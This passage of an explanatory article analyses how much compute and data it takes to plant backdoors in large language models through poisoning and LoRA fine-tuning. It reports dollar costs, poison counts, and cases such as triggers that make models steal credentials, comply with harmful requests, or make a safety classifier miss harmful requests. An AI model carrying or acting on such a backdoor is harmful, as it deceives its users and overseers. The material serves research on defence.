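# Compute and data requirements of backdoor attacks on large language models

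## What a backdoor attack is and which costs are in question

A backdoor in a large language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a topic or a circumstance such as the date, and the behaviour it sets off is called the payload. The model answers normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The idea came to language models from image recognition. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, trace it to a 2017 experiment that trained a network to misclassify pictures of stop signs with digitally added stickers. Their search found 65 papers on comparable attacks against language models.

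Researchers disagree about how much such an attack costs. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of backdoors that exploit a model's reasoning, argues that most of the methods it reviews need so much computing power and data that they are hard to use in practice. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) concludes from experiments that attacks through training data become easier as models grow. Part of the disagreement arises because "cost" covers several expenses that fall on different people.

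### How training puts a backdoor into a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. It computes those probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Even a small model has hundreds of millions of them.

Training sets the parameters. The model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and an algorithm then nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as

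L(θ) = −Σ log P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, …, x₁; θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, xₜ for the token at position t, and the sum runs over all positions. Researchers count the arithmetic in FLOP, one FLOP being a single operation, and the total rises both with the number of parameters and with the number of tokens.

Developers train language models in stages, starting with pretraining, which uses the most compute. In this stage the model learns from a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. A standard rule for using compute efficiently is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers call "Chinchilla-optimal", so a model with 13 billion parameters gets about 260 billion tokens. Fine-tuning then continues training on a much smaller dataset to teach the model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or do a particular job. A developer can fine-tune all the parameters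 or use a method that needs fewer resources, such as LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two small trained matrices, A and B, so that W′ = W + AB.

This procedure does not distinguish the examples a developer wants from those somebody else has slipped in. In data poisoning, an attacker exploits this by adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something the attacker chose. In Zhao and colleagues' notation, training on a poisoned dataset minimises the sum of two losses, L(f(x), y) + L(f(x\*), y_b), where x is a clean input, y is its proper answer, x\* is an input with the trigger, and y_b is the attacker's answer. The two terms hardly conflict, because the trigger distinguishes the two kinds of input, so a model can become good at both.

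In one harmless example, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters. They took the model from halfway through its pretraining and continued training it on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned text. Afterwards, the model continued English text in English unless the trigger appeared, which set off the payload, a switch to German.

Two numbers measure how well such a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, here the share of triggered prompts that the model continues in German. Clean accuracy measures how well the model behaves without the trigger, here the share of untriggered prompts that it continues in English. If 96 of 100 triggered prompts produce German and 2 of 100 untriggered ones do, the ASR is 96% and the clean accuracy is 98%. A model that always wrote German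 would have an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 0%, and its developer would quickly notice. Souly and colleagues also tested strings that resembled the trigger, to see how precisely the model had learned it.

Clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) don't mean quite the same thing from one paper to the next. On tasks harder than keeping to one language, even a model without a backdoor makes mistakes, so a backdoored model's clean accuracy is best compared with that model's score. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a study of small models that answer factual questions, a well-hidden backdoor leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88. The meaning of ASR varies more. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) drew 32 responses to each prompt and counted a success if the payload appeared in any of them. That is reasonable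 for an attacker who gets many attempts, but a payload that appears in only 5% of independent responses would score 81% by this measure. A generous definition of success can therefore make an attack appear to need little data or compute for its strength.

### The claim under test

Hu and colleagues study models that reason before they answer, usually by writing out intermediate steps known as a chain of thought. They sort backdoors into three classes by what happens to that reasoning. An associative backdoor ties a trigger directly to an output, so that the model skips its reasoning. A passive backdoor plants a rule or instruction that the model follows while it reasons. In an active backdoor, the model generalises a flawed pattern from examples in the prompt and applies it to the next problem. Active backdoors depend on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few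 demonstrations without any change to its parameters.

A model that solves sums line by line could have an associative, passive or active backdoor. With an associative backdoor, the trigger makes the model print a fixed number without any working. With a passive backdoor, the model does the working, then follows a planted rule and adds one to the total. With an active backdoor, the prompt begins with several worked sums that all contain the same mistake, and the model repeats that mistake when it solves a new sum.

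In section 7.3 of the survey, "Efficiency", Hu and colleagues write that associative and passive methods usually depend on fine-tuning the model or poisoning a great deal of its data, and so make "high demands on computational power and data availability". They argue that these demands keep the methods from scaling and limit their use in the real world. They contrast these methods with active attacks, which need only a few examples in a prompt, and recommend that research move towards attacks that bypass training altogether. Elsewhere they add that fine-tuning becomes less feasible as models grow, and that passive methods need many targeted examples and careful tuning.

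Section 7.3 contains no measurements, such as FLOP, hours of computing, prices or numbers of poisoned examples, and it names no model size at which the attacks stop being practical. Zhao and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Rethinking Reasoning*, had expressed this view before the survey, writing that backdoor attacks become extremely difficult as the models to be fine-tuned gain parameters. They gave this as a reason to study methods that need less compute, including LoRA, which is itself a form of fine-tuning. Section 7.3 does not distinguish between fine-tuning methods by how much compute they need.

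The word "usually" is needed because the survey includes associative and passive methods that change no parameters. The three classes describe what the model does once the trigger appears, so they are a poor guide to how much compute and data the attacker needed beforehand. The comparison with active attacks also involves effectiveness, because Hu and colleagues report in the survey's next section that attacks through the prompt alone have unstable effects and a lower ASR than those that use fine-tuning.

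### Five costs that the claim combines

"Computational power" most plainly means the compute that the attacker has to buy. This can be large for someone who fine-tunes a big model and close to nothing for someone who only writes text.

The victim's compute is separate from the attacker's. A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data supplies the compute for the whole run, but would have used almost all of it anyway. In the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, 250 poisoned documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

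Experimental papers often report compute used for the research itself rather than by an attacker or victim. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch to learn how many poisoned documents an attack takes, and an attacker who relies on their answer needs none of those runs. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the work, says earlier studies stayed small because pretraining is so expensive. That expense limits what researchers can find out, but it limits attackers only to the extent that they need to test their attacks beforehand. Some may need to do so. Fendley and colleagues point out that many papers on data poisoning assume an attacker who knows the victim's training procedure and can test the poison against it.

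"Data availability" is equally vague. It could refer to the number of poisoned examples, which is hard to compare across studies because examples vary in length. Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents that averaged 1,680 tokens. At their lowest setting, Hu, Hu and colleagues used ten times as many documents (2,500), but these averaged about 200 tokens, so the total was nearly the same, at roughly 500,000 tokens. Anthropic makes a related point about the web, that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could make that page longer.

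Someone also has to produce the examples, and how much work this takes depends on the payload. Hu, Hu and colleagues used a commercial language model to write up to 100 million tokens of varied prose, or 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, wrote 60 short examples by hand for each pair of companies to shift a model's preference between the two. The "numerous targeted examples" that Hu and colleagues complain about require this kind of work, which language models have reduced by writing fluent text on request.

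The fifth cost is access to the training process. Poisoned examples have no effect until someone trains a model on them, and a person with unlimited compute and a million finished documents may still have no way of getting them into a developer's dataset. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle. In its view, attackers were already limited more by whether they could reach the data at all than by how many examples they could insert. Hu and colleagues also treat access as a serious difficulty, but they discuss it under "Feasibility", separately from their argument about efficiency.

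### Three attackers who pay differently

Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies data that the victim trains on, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training and supplies the finished model. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) divide attacks on AI agents (models that browse the web and operate software) more finely, by where the attacker enters the supply chain. Three types of attacker are enough for discussing cost.

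One kind of attacker trains and publishes a complete model or a LoRA adapter, a small file of added matrices that a user attaches to a model they already have. The attacker must persuade people to use it, and repositories of free models offer many potential users. Fendley and colleagues put the downloads of the four most popular models on Hugging Face, the best-known repository, at over 250 million. This attacker pays for all the compute that goes into the backdoor but is hardly constrained in how much data they can poison. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), an outsider has to keep the poison to a small share of the data, 5% or less in most studies, to avoid alerting the developer, whereas a malicious developer can poison any share, up to the entire dataset. The maker of an adapter, the attacker in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026),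 has the same freedom because they control the whole training set.

Another kind of attacker supplies fine-tuning data. Companies buy datasets, download them or pay contractors to write examples, and any of these sources can be dishonest. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) makes the usual assumptions that the supplier contributes a small part of the data and cannot change the model, the training code or its settings, or see what users later type. The victim fine-tunes the model independently. The attacker must produce the examples and gain a position of trust from which to deliver them. It is uncertain how easily an attacker could gain that position. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a possibility, but note that researchers have studied the practicality of such access less than they have for web data.

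The remaining attacker puts text on the public web and waits for a developer to collect it for pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues assume an attacker of this sort who knows nothing about the model's design, the rest of the data or the later stages of training. Such an attacker needs no one's trust, since anyone can publish a page, but cannot control which pages end up in a training set. According to Graf and colleagues, an attacker who needs n poisoned documents in the final dataset must make about n/p attempts, where p is the probability that any one attempt ends up there. If p is one in a thousand, getting 250 documents into the dataset takes about 250,000 attempts.

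Some cases fall in between. Developers of agents often have a strong model use websites and tools, record what it does, and fine-tune a cheaper model on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls only a page or tool that the strong model uses can corrupt those recordings, and so poison a private fine-tuning dataset with only a web author's access.

When the attacker is the supplier or the web author, the victim trains the model and pays for the compute. A developer who trains a model ten times as large pays far more, but the attacker's computing costs do not change. The argument that large models are too expensive to backdoor therefore applies in full only to the attacker who publishes a model. It can apply to the other two only if larger models also require more poisoned data.

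### Poison count and poisoning rate

Researchers state the amount of poison as either a count or a rate. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training data. Fendley and colleagues define the poisoning rate as that count divided by the total number of training examples, but researchers studying pretraining often calculate the rate from tokens instead of examples.

Imagine two models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 10 billion, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The smaller is trained on 20 billion tokens and the larger on 200 billion. Suppose that 200 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each, or 0.001% of the training data, are just enough to plant a backdoor in the smaller model. If success depends on the poisoning rate, the attacker needs 2,000 documents for the larger model, which is ten times the work. If success depends on the count of poisoned documents,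 200 are still enough, although they make up only 0.0001% of the larger model's data.

If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models look safer, because their larger datasets dilute the poison. They look more exposed if a fixed number of documents is enough, since the attacker needs no more documents than before and a larger dataset draws on more sources in which to place them. Souly and colleagues argue that earlier work on pretraining built in the first assumption by fixing a percentage, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters, that would mean about 155,000 documents of the length they used, which Anthropic considers unrealistic. Their own experiments support a fixed number for simple payloads and models of up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

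Many experiments cannot show whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. Hu, Hu and colleagues found that attack success rate (ASR) rose with model size at a fixed poisoning rate of 0.1%, but they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned examples was fixed too. Their result helps show whether larger models learn a backdoor more readily from the same data, but not what happens when the data grows with the model, as it normally does. To separate the two effects, experiments have to vary the poisoned and clean data independently. *SilentCall* (2026) did this in 161 fine-tuning runs and found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned the backdoor, while enough clean data kept the backdoor from activating without the trigger.

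Clean data can also help a backdoor form. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers. Another copy of the same model had written the lists under an instruction to answer in German, though the lists themselves contained no German. The model trained on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German on 72% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. The number of poisoned lists was the same, but their share of the data had fallen from 100% to under 5%. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean data produced German in at most 4% of answers. The researchers' explanation is that the trigger and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so nothing in those lists links the German to the trigger in particular, whereas the clean lists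 show the task without the trigger. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and unrelated clean data did not produce it by itself. An attacker who supplies only part of a dataset may therefore get some of the data the attack needs from the victim.

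## The compute needed to fine-tune a backdoor into a model

An attacker who publishes a backdoored model or adapter has to train it, which requires both arithmetic and memory. A slow machine can still finish the arithmetic given enough time, but training cannot start on a machine with too little memory.

### Arithmetic

Engineers estimate training compute as C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To predict a token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more, two to pass the error back through the layers and two to calculate the change. The estimate leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another (attention), which is minor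 for short texts and grows with their length.

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, including both clean and poisoned examples. That is 5 million tokens, so training takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁶) = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Nvidia lists a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic for its H100 data-centre GPU. At 40% of that peak, or about 400 trillion operations per second, the run would take about ten minutes on one H100. Pretraining the same model on 20 tokens per parameter would take 32,000 times as much compute.

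### Memory

The ten-minute job does not fit on one H100, which has 80 GB of memory. In the usual set-up, each parameter takes up 2 bytes, and its gradient, which indicates the direction to adjust it, takes up another 2. Adam, the most common training algorithm, stores two running averages of past gradients for each parameter, and training also keeps a more precise copy of the parameter itself. These three numbers take up 4 bytes each. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model, not counting the memory needed to process the text. Engineers can reduce this by storing the averages less precisely or moving some of the data to the computer's main memory, but this slows training.

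The hardware in an older experiment is consistent with the estimate of 16 bytes per parameter. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProAttack, which uses the wording of a prompt as the trigger and leaves every poisoned example correctly labelled. It reached an ASR of nearly 100% on text classification. The researchers trained models of a few hundred million parameters on a 24 GB consumer graphics card, but used a 40 GB data-centre card for a model with 1.3 billion. By the same estimate, that model needs about 21 GB before it processes any text.

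LoRA avoids most of this memory use because only the adapter, which is small, needs gradients and running averages. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains 16.8 million numbers, while two LoRA matrices of rank 16 (the shared inner dimension of A and B) contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. LoRA also skips calculating changes to the frozen weights, which cuts the arithmetic from about six operations per parameter and token to about four. In 4-bit LoRA, also called QLoRA, the frozen weights take up half a byte each, and the software expands them to 16 bits whenever it computes with them. This saves memory but no arithmetic, and the conversion takes some extra time.

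The table applies these rules to the same 5 million tokens. It assumes an adapter with 0.6% as many parameters as the model. In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb gives this share for a backdoored model of about 7 billion parameters. The memory figures are minimums because they leave out working space.

| Model size | Method | Memory | 80 GB GPUs, at least | Arithmetic (FLOP) | H100 time at 40% of peak |
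|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Full fine-tuning | 128 GB | 2 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 10 minutes |
| 8 billion | LoRA | 17 GB | 1 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 7 minutes |
| 8 billion | 4-bit LoRA | 5 GB | 1 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 7 minutes or more |
| 70 billion | Full fine-tuning | 1,120 GB | 14 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 88 minutes |
| 70 billion | LoRA | 147 GB | 2 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 58 minutes |
| 70 billion | 4-bit LoRA | 42 GB | 1 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 58 minutes or more |

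With 4-bit LoRA, the 70-billion-parameter model needs only a third of the memory that full fine-tuning requires for the 8-billion-parameter one.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, is one of the largest open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), with about 1 trillion parameters. Full fine-tuning needs about 16,000 GB of memory, or 200 GPUs with 80 GB each. In 4-bit form the weights take about 500 GB, so LoRA training fits on a single server with eight such GPUs if the adapter is small. LoRA training also takes relatively little compute, because K2 is a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some of the parameters process each token. K2 uses about 32 billion per token, so training on 5 million tokens takes roughly 6.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than half the figure for the 70-billion-parameter model in the table.

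Renting that server would cost only $20 an hour at $2.50 per GPU-hour, the rate that *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) appears to have assumed for the older A100. A real run would be less efficient than the estimate because GPUs that share a model spend time exchanging data. Software for training such large models is also harder to set up.

### The argument that large models are out of reach

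Zhao and colleagues sort attacks by how much of the model they train, and they see full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, as difficult for large models. Memory estimates support this, since an attacker with one 80 GB GPU can fully fine-tune a model of at most 5 billion parameters in the usual set-up.

An attacker can use parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA, which the survey treats separately, and these remove most of the compute obstacle. The efficiency argument in *Rethinking Reasoning* therefore applies mainly to full fine-tuning.

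An attacker with some money could even fully fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model. Two eight-GPU servers have enough memory for it and would cost $40 an hour at the same rate. The attacker would also need to know how to split a training run across machines. The student-scale project *Silent Sabotage* used Nvidia's software for parallel training to poison two smaller models, each with 7 billion parameters, on a cluster with H100 and H200 GPUs.

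### Whether LoRA weakens a backdoor

LoRA can replace full fine-tuning in a backdoor attack only if a small adapter can hold the backdoor, and there is some theoretical reason to expect an adapter to learn one less readily. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compared how strongly poisoned examples affect training under the two methods. Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the model's output on another. In full fine-tuning, a layer's contribution to the kernel includes the term hᵀh′, where h and h′ are the layer's input vectors for the two examples. With LoRA, the term becomes hᵀAᵀAh′. The matrix A compresses each vector from n numbers to r, where r is the rank, and the adapter cannot learn from whatever A discards. A trigger is often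 a small addition to an otherwise ordinary input, so the compression may remove some of what distinguishes it.

The result holds when the rank is no larger than n and the random values that A starts with have a variance below 1/n. Ordinary LoRA meets both conditions, since users choose ranks far below n and the standard software sets the variance to 1/(3n). Raising the rank to n and the variance to 1/n removes the difference from full fine-tuning. The proof also assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that the two methods differ in only one layer. No real model satisfies these assumptions, but Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments at several poisoning rates. However, they also found that LoRA was more vulnerable than full fine-tuning to untargeted poisoning, which makes a model worse at its task.

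Even if LoRA produces a weaker backdoor than another method does from the same poisoned data, that backdoor can still be strong enough for an attack. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tested the assumption that an adapter's small size limits the attack and found that poisoned training data reliably produces backdoored adapters. Someone who makes an adapter can also choose the rank and the starting variance, and can add more poison if the first attempt is too weak. A supplier of fine-tuning data can only add poison, and only up to the point where the developer notices. Any protection LoRA gives therefore mainly benefits developers who use it to train on other people's data.

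LoRA gives less protection to developers who start from a model that is already poisoned. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) used full fine-tuning on 1,500 poisoned examples to plant backdoors, then tested whether further training would remove them. Ordinary LoRA is poor at removing them because the backdoor is in the frozen weights, which LoRA does not change. The paper proposes a modified version, RoRA, that adds a penalty to make the model less sensitive to triggers.

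### Measured costs

Li, Li and colleagues measured the cost of an attack from start to finish. In their system, AutoBackdoor, a language model chooses a trigger, writes the poisoned examples, checks and revises them, and launches the fine-tuning. They timed it on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with 100 poisoned examples. Their training sets also contained 1,000 clean examples from a public dataset. LoRA training took 5.5 minutes and 0.09 GPU-hours on an A100. The whole process took about 21 minutes and 0.12 GPU-hours. The GPU time cost roughly $0.30, and using a commercial model to write the data cost another $0.02. The $0.30 covers only the time when the GPU was working. Renting it for all 21 minutes would cost about $0.90 at the same rate.

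The attack mostly worked at this price. With 100 poisoned examples, the backdoored Llama model recommended a chosen brand on 89% of triggered prompts and asserted a chosen falsehood on 95%. Qwen-2.5-7B, a similar-sized model from Alibaba, asserted the falsehood on only 44% of triggered prompts, which rose to 63% when the researchers doubled the number of poisoned examples. The extra examples would add only pennies to the cost.

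In October 2026, ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* described a more dangerous backdoor that cost somewhat more to train. The model was meant to behave normally inside a coding agent until a trigger made it steal credentials. The security company first trained two poisoned versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and a clean one for comparison, in about 40 minutes altogether. It then used 4-bit LoRA to fine-tune a 7.6-billion-parameter model on a single Nvidia L4 with 24 GB of memory, which took about 2.5 hours and cost about $8. The whole project cost less than $50. The larger model produced the payload on all 50 triggered test prompts and behaved correctly on all 50 clean ones. Fifty trials cannot rule out a true rate of around 94%, though the difference would matter little to an attacker.

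ProjectDiscovery trained for much longer than Li, Li and colleagues, although it used fewer examples (625). The L4 is a slower chip, and each example included the coding agent's full instructions and descriptions of 11 tools. Compute depends on the number of training tokens, so a few hundred long examples can require more of it than a thousand short ones. Long examples also need more working memory, so the 4-bit format is useful on a 24 GB card even though the model's 16-bit weights, at about 15 GB, would fit.

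Backdooring larger models has not cost much more. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada backdoored five open-weight models from four companies, with between 8 billion and 117 billion parameters, using one LoRA adapter and one GPU for each. Training took 14 minutes for the smallest and a few hours for a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters on every token, and Mada puts the compute cost at about $30. The largest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, comes in a 4-bit format that fits on an 80 GB GPU, and uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token. The trigger was the software project that the code belonged to. In tests on 941 prompts, all five models added a harmless marker to their code whenever the trigger was present and never otherwise. This kind of trigger is harder to teach than a fixed word because a model has to recognise the project from many small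 cues. Most of the 2,500 training examples in a typical run were clean ones that taught the model not to add the marker when the trigger was absent.

Other demonstrations cost about as little. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, spent under $100 and about an hour getting a model to write vulnerable code, and found larger models easier to compromise. In the smallest of these demonstrations, Origin used LoRA and about 200 synthetic examples on a desktop computer to backdoor a model with half a billion parameters. *Sleeper agents*, an independent reproduction of work by Microsoft researchers, planted a backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B with 4-bit LoRA, using a notebook that runs on a GPU Google provides for free.

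Several of these demonstrations come from companies that sell security products and have an interest in making the attack look easy. However, their figures are close to those of Li, Li and colleagues and to what the FLOP and memory estimates predict. None of these figures includes wages.

### What raises the bill

Some payloads are harder to teach. Li, Li and colleagues tried to make a 14-billion-parameter model recommend accepting any scientific paper that contained the trigger. When they trained it directly on poisoned reviews, the ASR stayed below 23% even with half the data poisoned. The ASR rose to 56% when they first taught the model to review papers and then added the backdoor in a second round of training. An attacker here needs two rounds of training on whole papers and gets a less reliable backdoor than with easier payloads. The researchers suspect that the length of the papers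 dilutes the trigger's influence.

Training a backdoor to respond to several triggers also takes more compute than training it to respond to one. *EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker whose users speak different languages or dialects, so that a word common in one group's prompts hardly appears in another's. In the conventional approach, each new trigger requires a new poisoned dataset and another round of training. The model may then forget the earlier triggers, and as triggers accumulate, it may start to mistake ordinary text for a trigger and produce the payload.

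An attacker who adds triggers one at a time may need to repeat earlier data to keep the model from forgetting the earlier triggers, which makes compute grow faster than the number of triggers. Adding ten triggers this way, with all the earlier data repeated in each round, takes 55 datasets' worth of training (1 + 2 + ... + 10) instead of ten. At AutoBackdoor's 0.09 GPU-hours per dataset, that is about 5 GPU-hours, or $12. An attacker who knows all the triggers in advance can avoid most of this by training on them together. Li, Li and colleagues tested a multi-trigger attack with 200 poisoned examples, and it reached an ASR of 97% for the brand recommendation on Llama, about the same as attacks with one trigger.

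Yan and colleagues remove the need for repeated training. Their method trains the model to respond to a single point in its embedding space, where words are represented as lists of numbers. The attacker can later link more words to that point without retraining the rest of the model. They report an ASR near 100% in an average of 0.53 seconds, presumably the time it takes to link a word once the backdoor is in place. The method works only for an attacker who controls the model, since someone who only supplies text cannot edit embeddings.

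Failed attempts add to the compute needed. Results vary by chance because the adapter starts from random values and the examples arrive in random order. When ProjectDiscovery trained its 1.5-billion-parameter model three times on data with 1% poison, the ASR varied between 75% and 98%. An attack that works on one model may also fail on another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, ran several published attacks under uniform conditions and found that effectiveness depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with size. Earlier work had reported that one backdoor carried over almost perfectly between languages in larger models, but it failed completely in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters.

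An attacker therefore has to experiment, but experiments at this scale are affordable. ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 in total, including $8 on its final run. Li, Li and colleagues' main comparisons cover three models, five attack methods, four amounts of poison and two payloads, or 120 combinations. If each took as long to train as the one they timed, all 120 would use about 11 GPU-hours and cost $27. Time may be a greater constraint than money for a small team. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a day of trying different approaches on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, for which computing costs almost nothing.

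With a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a copy of its own model on them and charges by the token. This lets people who own no GPU fine-tune models of any size whose weights are secret. Li, Li and colleagues uploaded poisoned datasets to OpenAI's service and obtained an ASR of 98% on GPT-4o-mini with 100 poisoned examples, and over 99% on the larger GPT-4o with 200.

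Fine-tuning through the service costs more per token than fine-tuning a small open model on a rented GPU. OpenAI charged $25 per million training tokens when it opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning in 2024, so the 5 million tokens in the example above would have cost $125. A set of 1,200 examples of 200 tokens each would have cost $6 per pass through the data. The attacker also never receives the weights, so they cannot publish the model for others to download and can reach victims only through an application they run on top of it. The provider can inspect the training data before training, although in these tests OpenAI's service accepted the poisoned examples.

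## How many poisoned examples fine-tuning takes

If an attacker only supplies fine-tuning data, the effort required depends mainly on how many poisoned examples the developer's dataset must contain and whether that number grows with the dataset's size.

### Early estimates

Wan, Wallace and colleagues gave an early estimate in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). According to Souly and colleagues, this attack needed only about 100 poisoned examples to make Google's language model T5 treat a chosen word or phrase as negative.

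Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, reported poisoning rates instead of the number of poisoned examples. Their trigger has two parts, one in the instruction and one in the text the instruction applies to, and the payload is meant to appear only when both are present. In one task, the model labeled short messages by emotion, and the payload was a fixed label. LLaMA-7B reached an ASR of 100% at a 3% poisoning rate. They concluded that LLaMA-13B needed at least 5% and LLaMA-30B at least 10% for similar performance.

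The clean training set had 16,000 messages, so these rates correspond to 480, 800 and 1,600 poisoned examples. The attacker also had to write correctly labeled counterexamples that contained only part of the trigger or had its parts in the wrong places. There were five sets of these, each as large as the poisoned set, so a rate of 10% meant another 8,000 examples. The attacker in that study publishes the finished model and could add that many examples, but a supplier of fine-tuning data could not.

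*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks by their ASR under uniform training settings. Its main results show how much ASR varies with the payload, but they don't establish the minimum amount of poison needed. When the payload was compliance with harmful requests, five kinds of trigger all reached an ASR between 82% and 88% on Llama-2-7B. When the payload was a slanted opinion about a topic, the ASR ranged from 5% to 65%. The compliance figures should be compared with the rates of compliance without a trigger, which were 21% for the original model and 27% to 38% for the backdoored versions.

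### Changing the amount of clean data

Souly and colleagues note that earlier studies of fine-tuning often reported only the percentage of poisoned examples, and that none measured how the attack's success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Huang and colleagues, for example, used the same 16,000 clean messages throughout, so their results can't show whether the attack on LLaMA-7B needed 480 poisoned examples or 3% of the dataset, whatever its size.

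Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with those requests when they contained a trigger. The training data combined harmless instructions with ordinary answers, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions that contained the trigger and had compliant answers. They trained once on the shuffled data and ran each setting five times. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

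The backdoor was also precise. One model trained on 1,000 examples, of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused every harmful request without the trigger, and 93% of those that contained a similar-looking string. Its score on a test of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, but a version fine-tuned without poisoned examples scored only 50%. The drop would therefore have given a developer no reason to suspect a backdoor.

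This experiment tests dilution only with harmless instructions, which have little in common with the poisoned examples. The researchers increased those instructions to 100,000 but always included exactly as many refusals as poisoned examples. A developer who adds thousands of refusals might make the attack harder, but the Llama results do not cover that case.

A second experiment, on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, does not have this limitation. The payload was a switch from English to German, and the clean examples had the same kind of questions as the poisoned ones, but with English answers. Souly and colleagues uploaded datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The evidence is weaker for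 the largest dataset because cost limited the researchers to a single run at most settings.

When the harmful-compliance experiment was repeated on GPT-3.5-turbo, the amount of clean data again mattered little, but the model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models, so the reason could be the fine-tuning method, the training settings or the size of the model.

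Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found a similar pattern in constitutional classifiers, which are language models that screen requests and flag harmful ones before another model answers them. The payload was a failure to flag a harmful request. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA on about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples, and added up to 32 poisoned ones. At each size, 32 were enough to raise the ASR to nearly 100%, although their share of the data fell from 0.4% to 0.1%. The largest dataset was only about four times the size of the smallest, but the datasets contained many correctly labeled harmful requests, which are the clean examples most likely to counteract the poison.

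### How slowly the count grows

Souly and colleagues fitted equations to their results with symbolic regression, a method that searches through combinations of simple mathematical operations for one that matches the data. For Llama, it produced

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the number of training examples and β is the poison count. To find the count that gives an ASR of 80%, divide both sides by 0.86 and take natural logarithms. The result is

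0.86^β · ln n = 0.072

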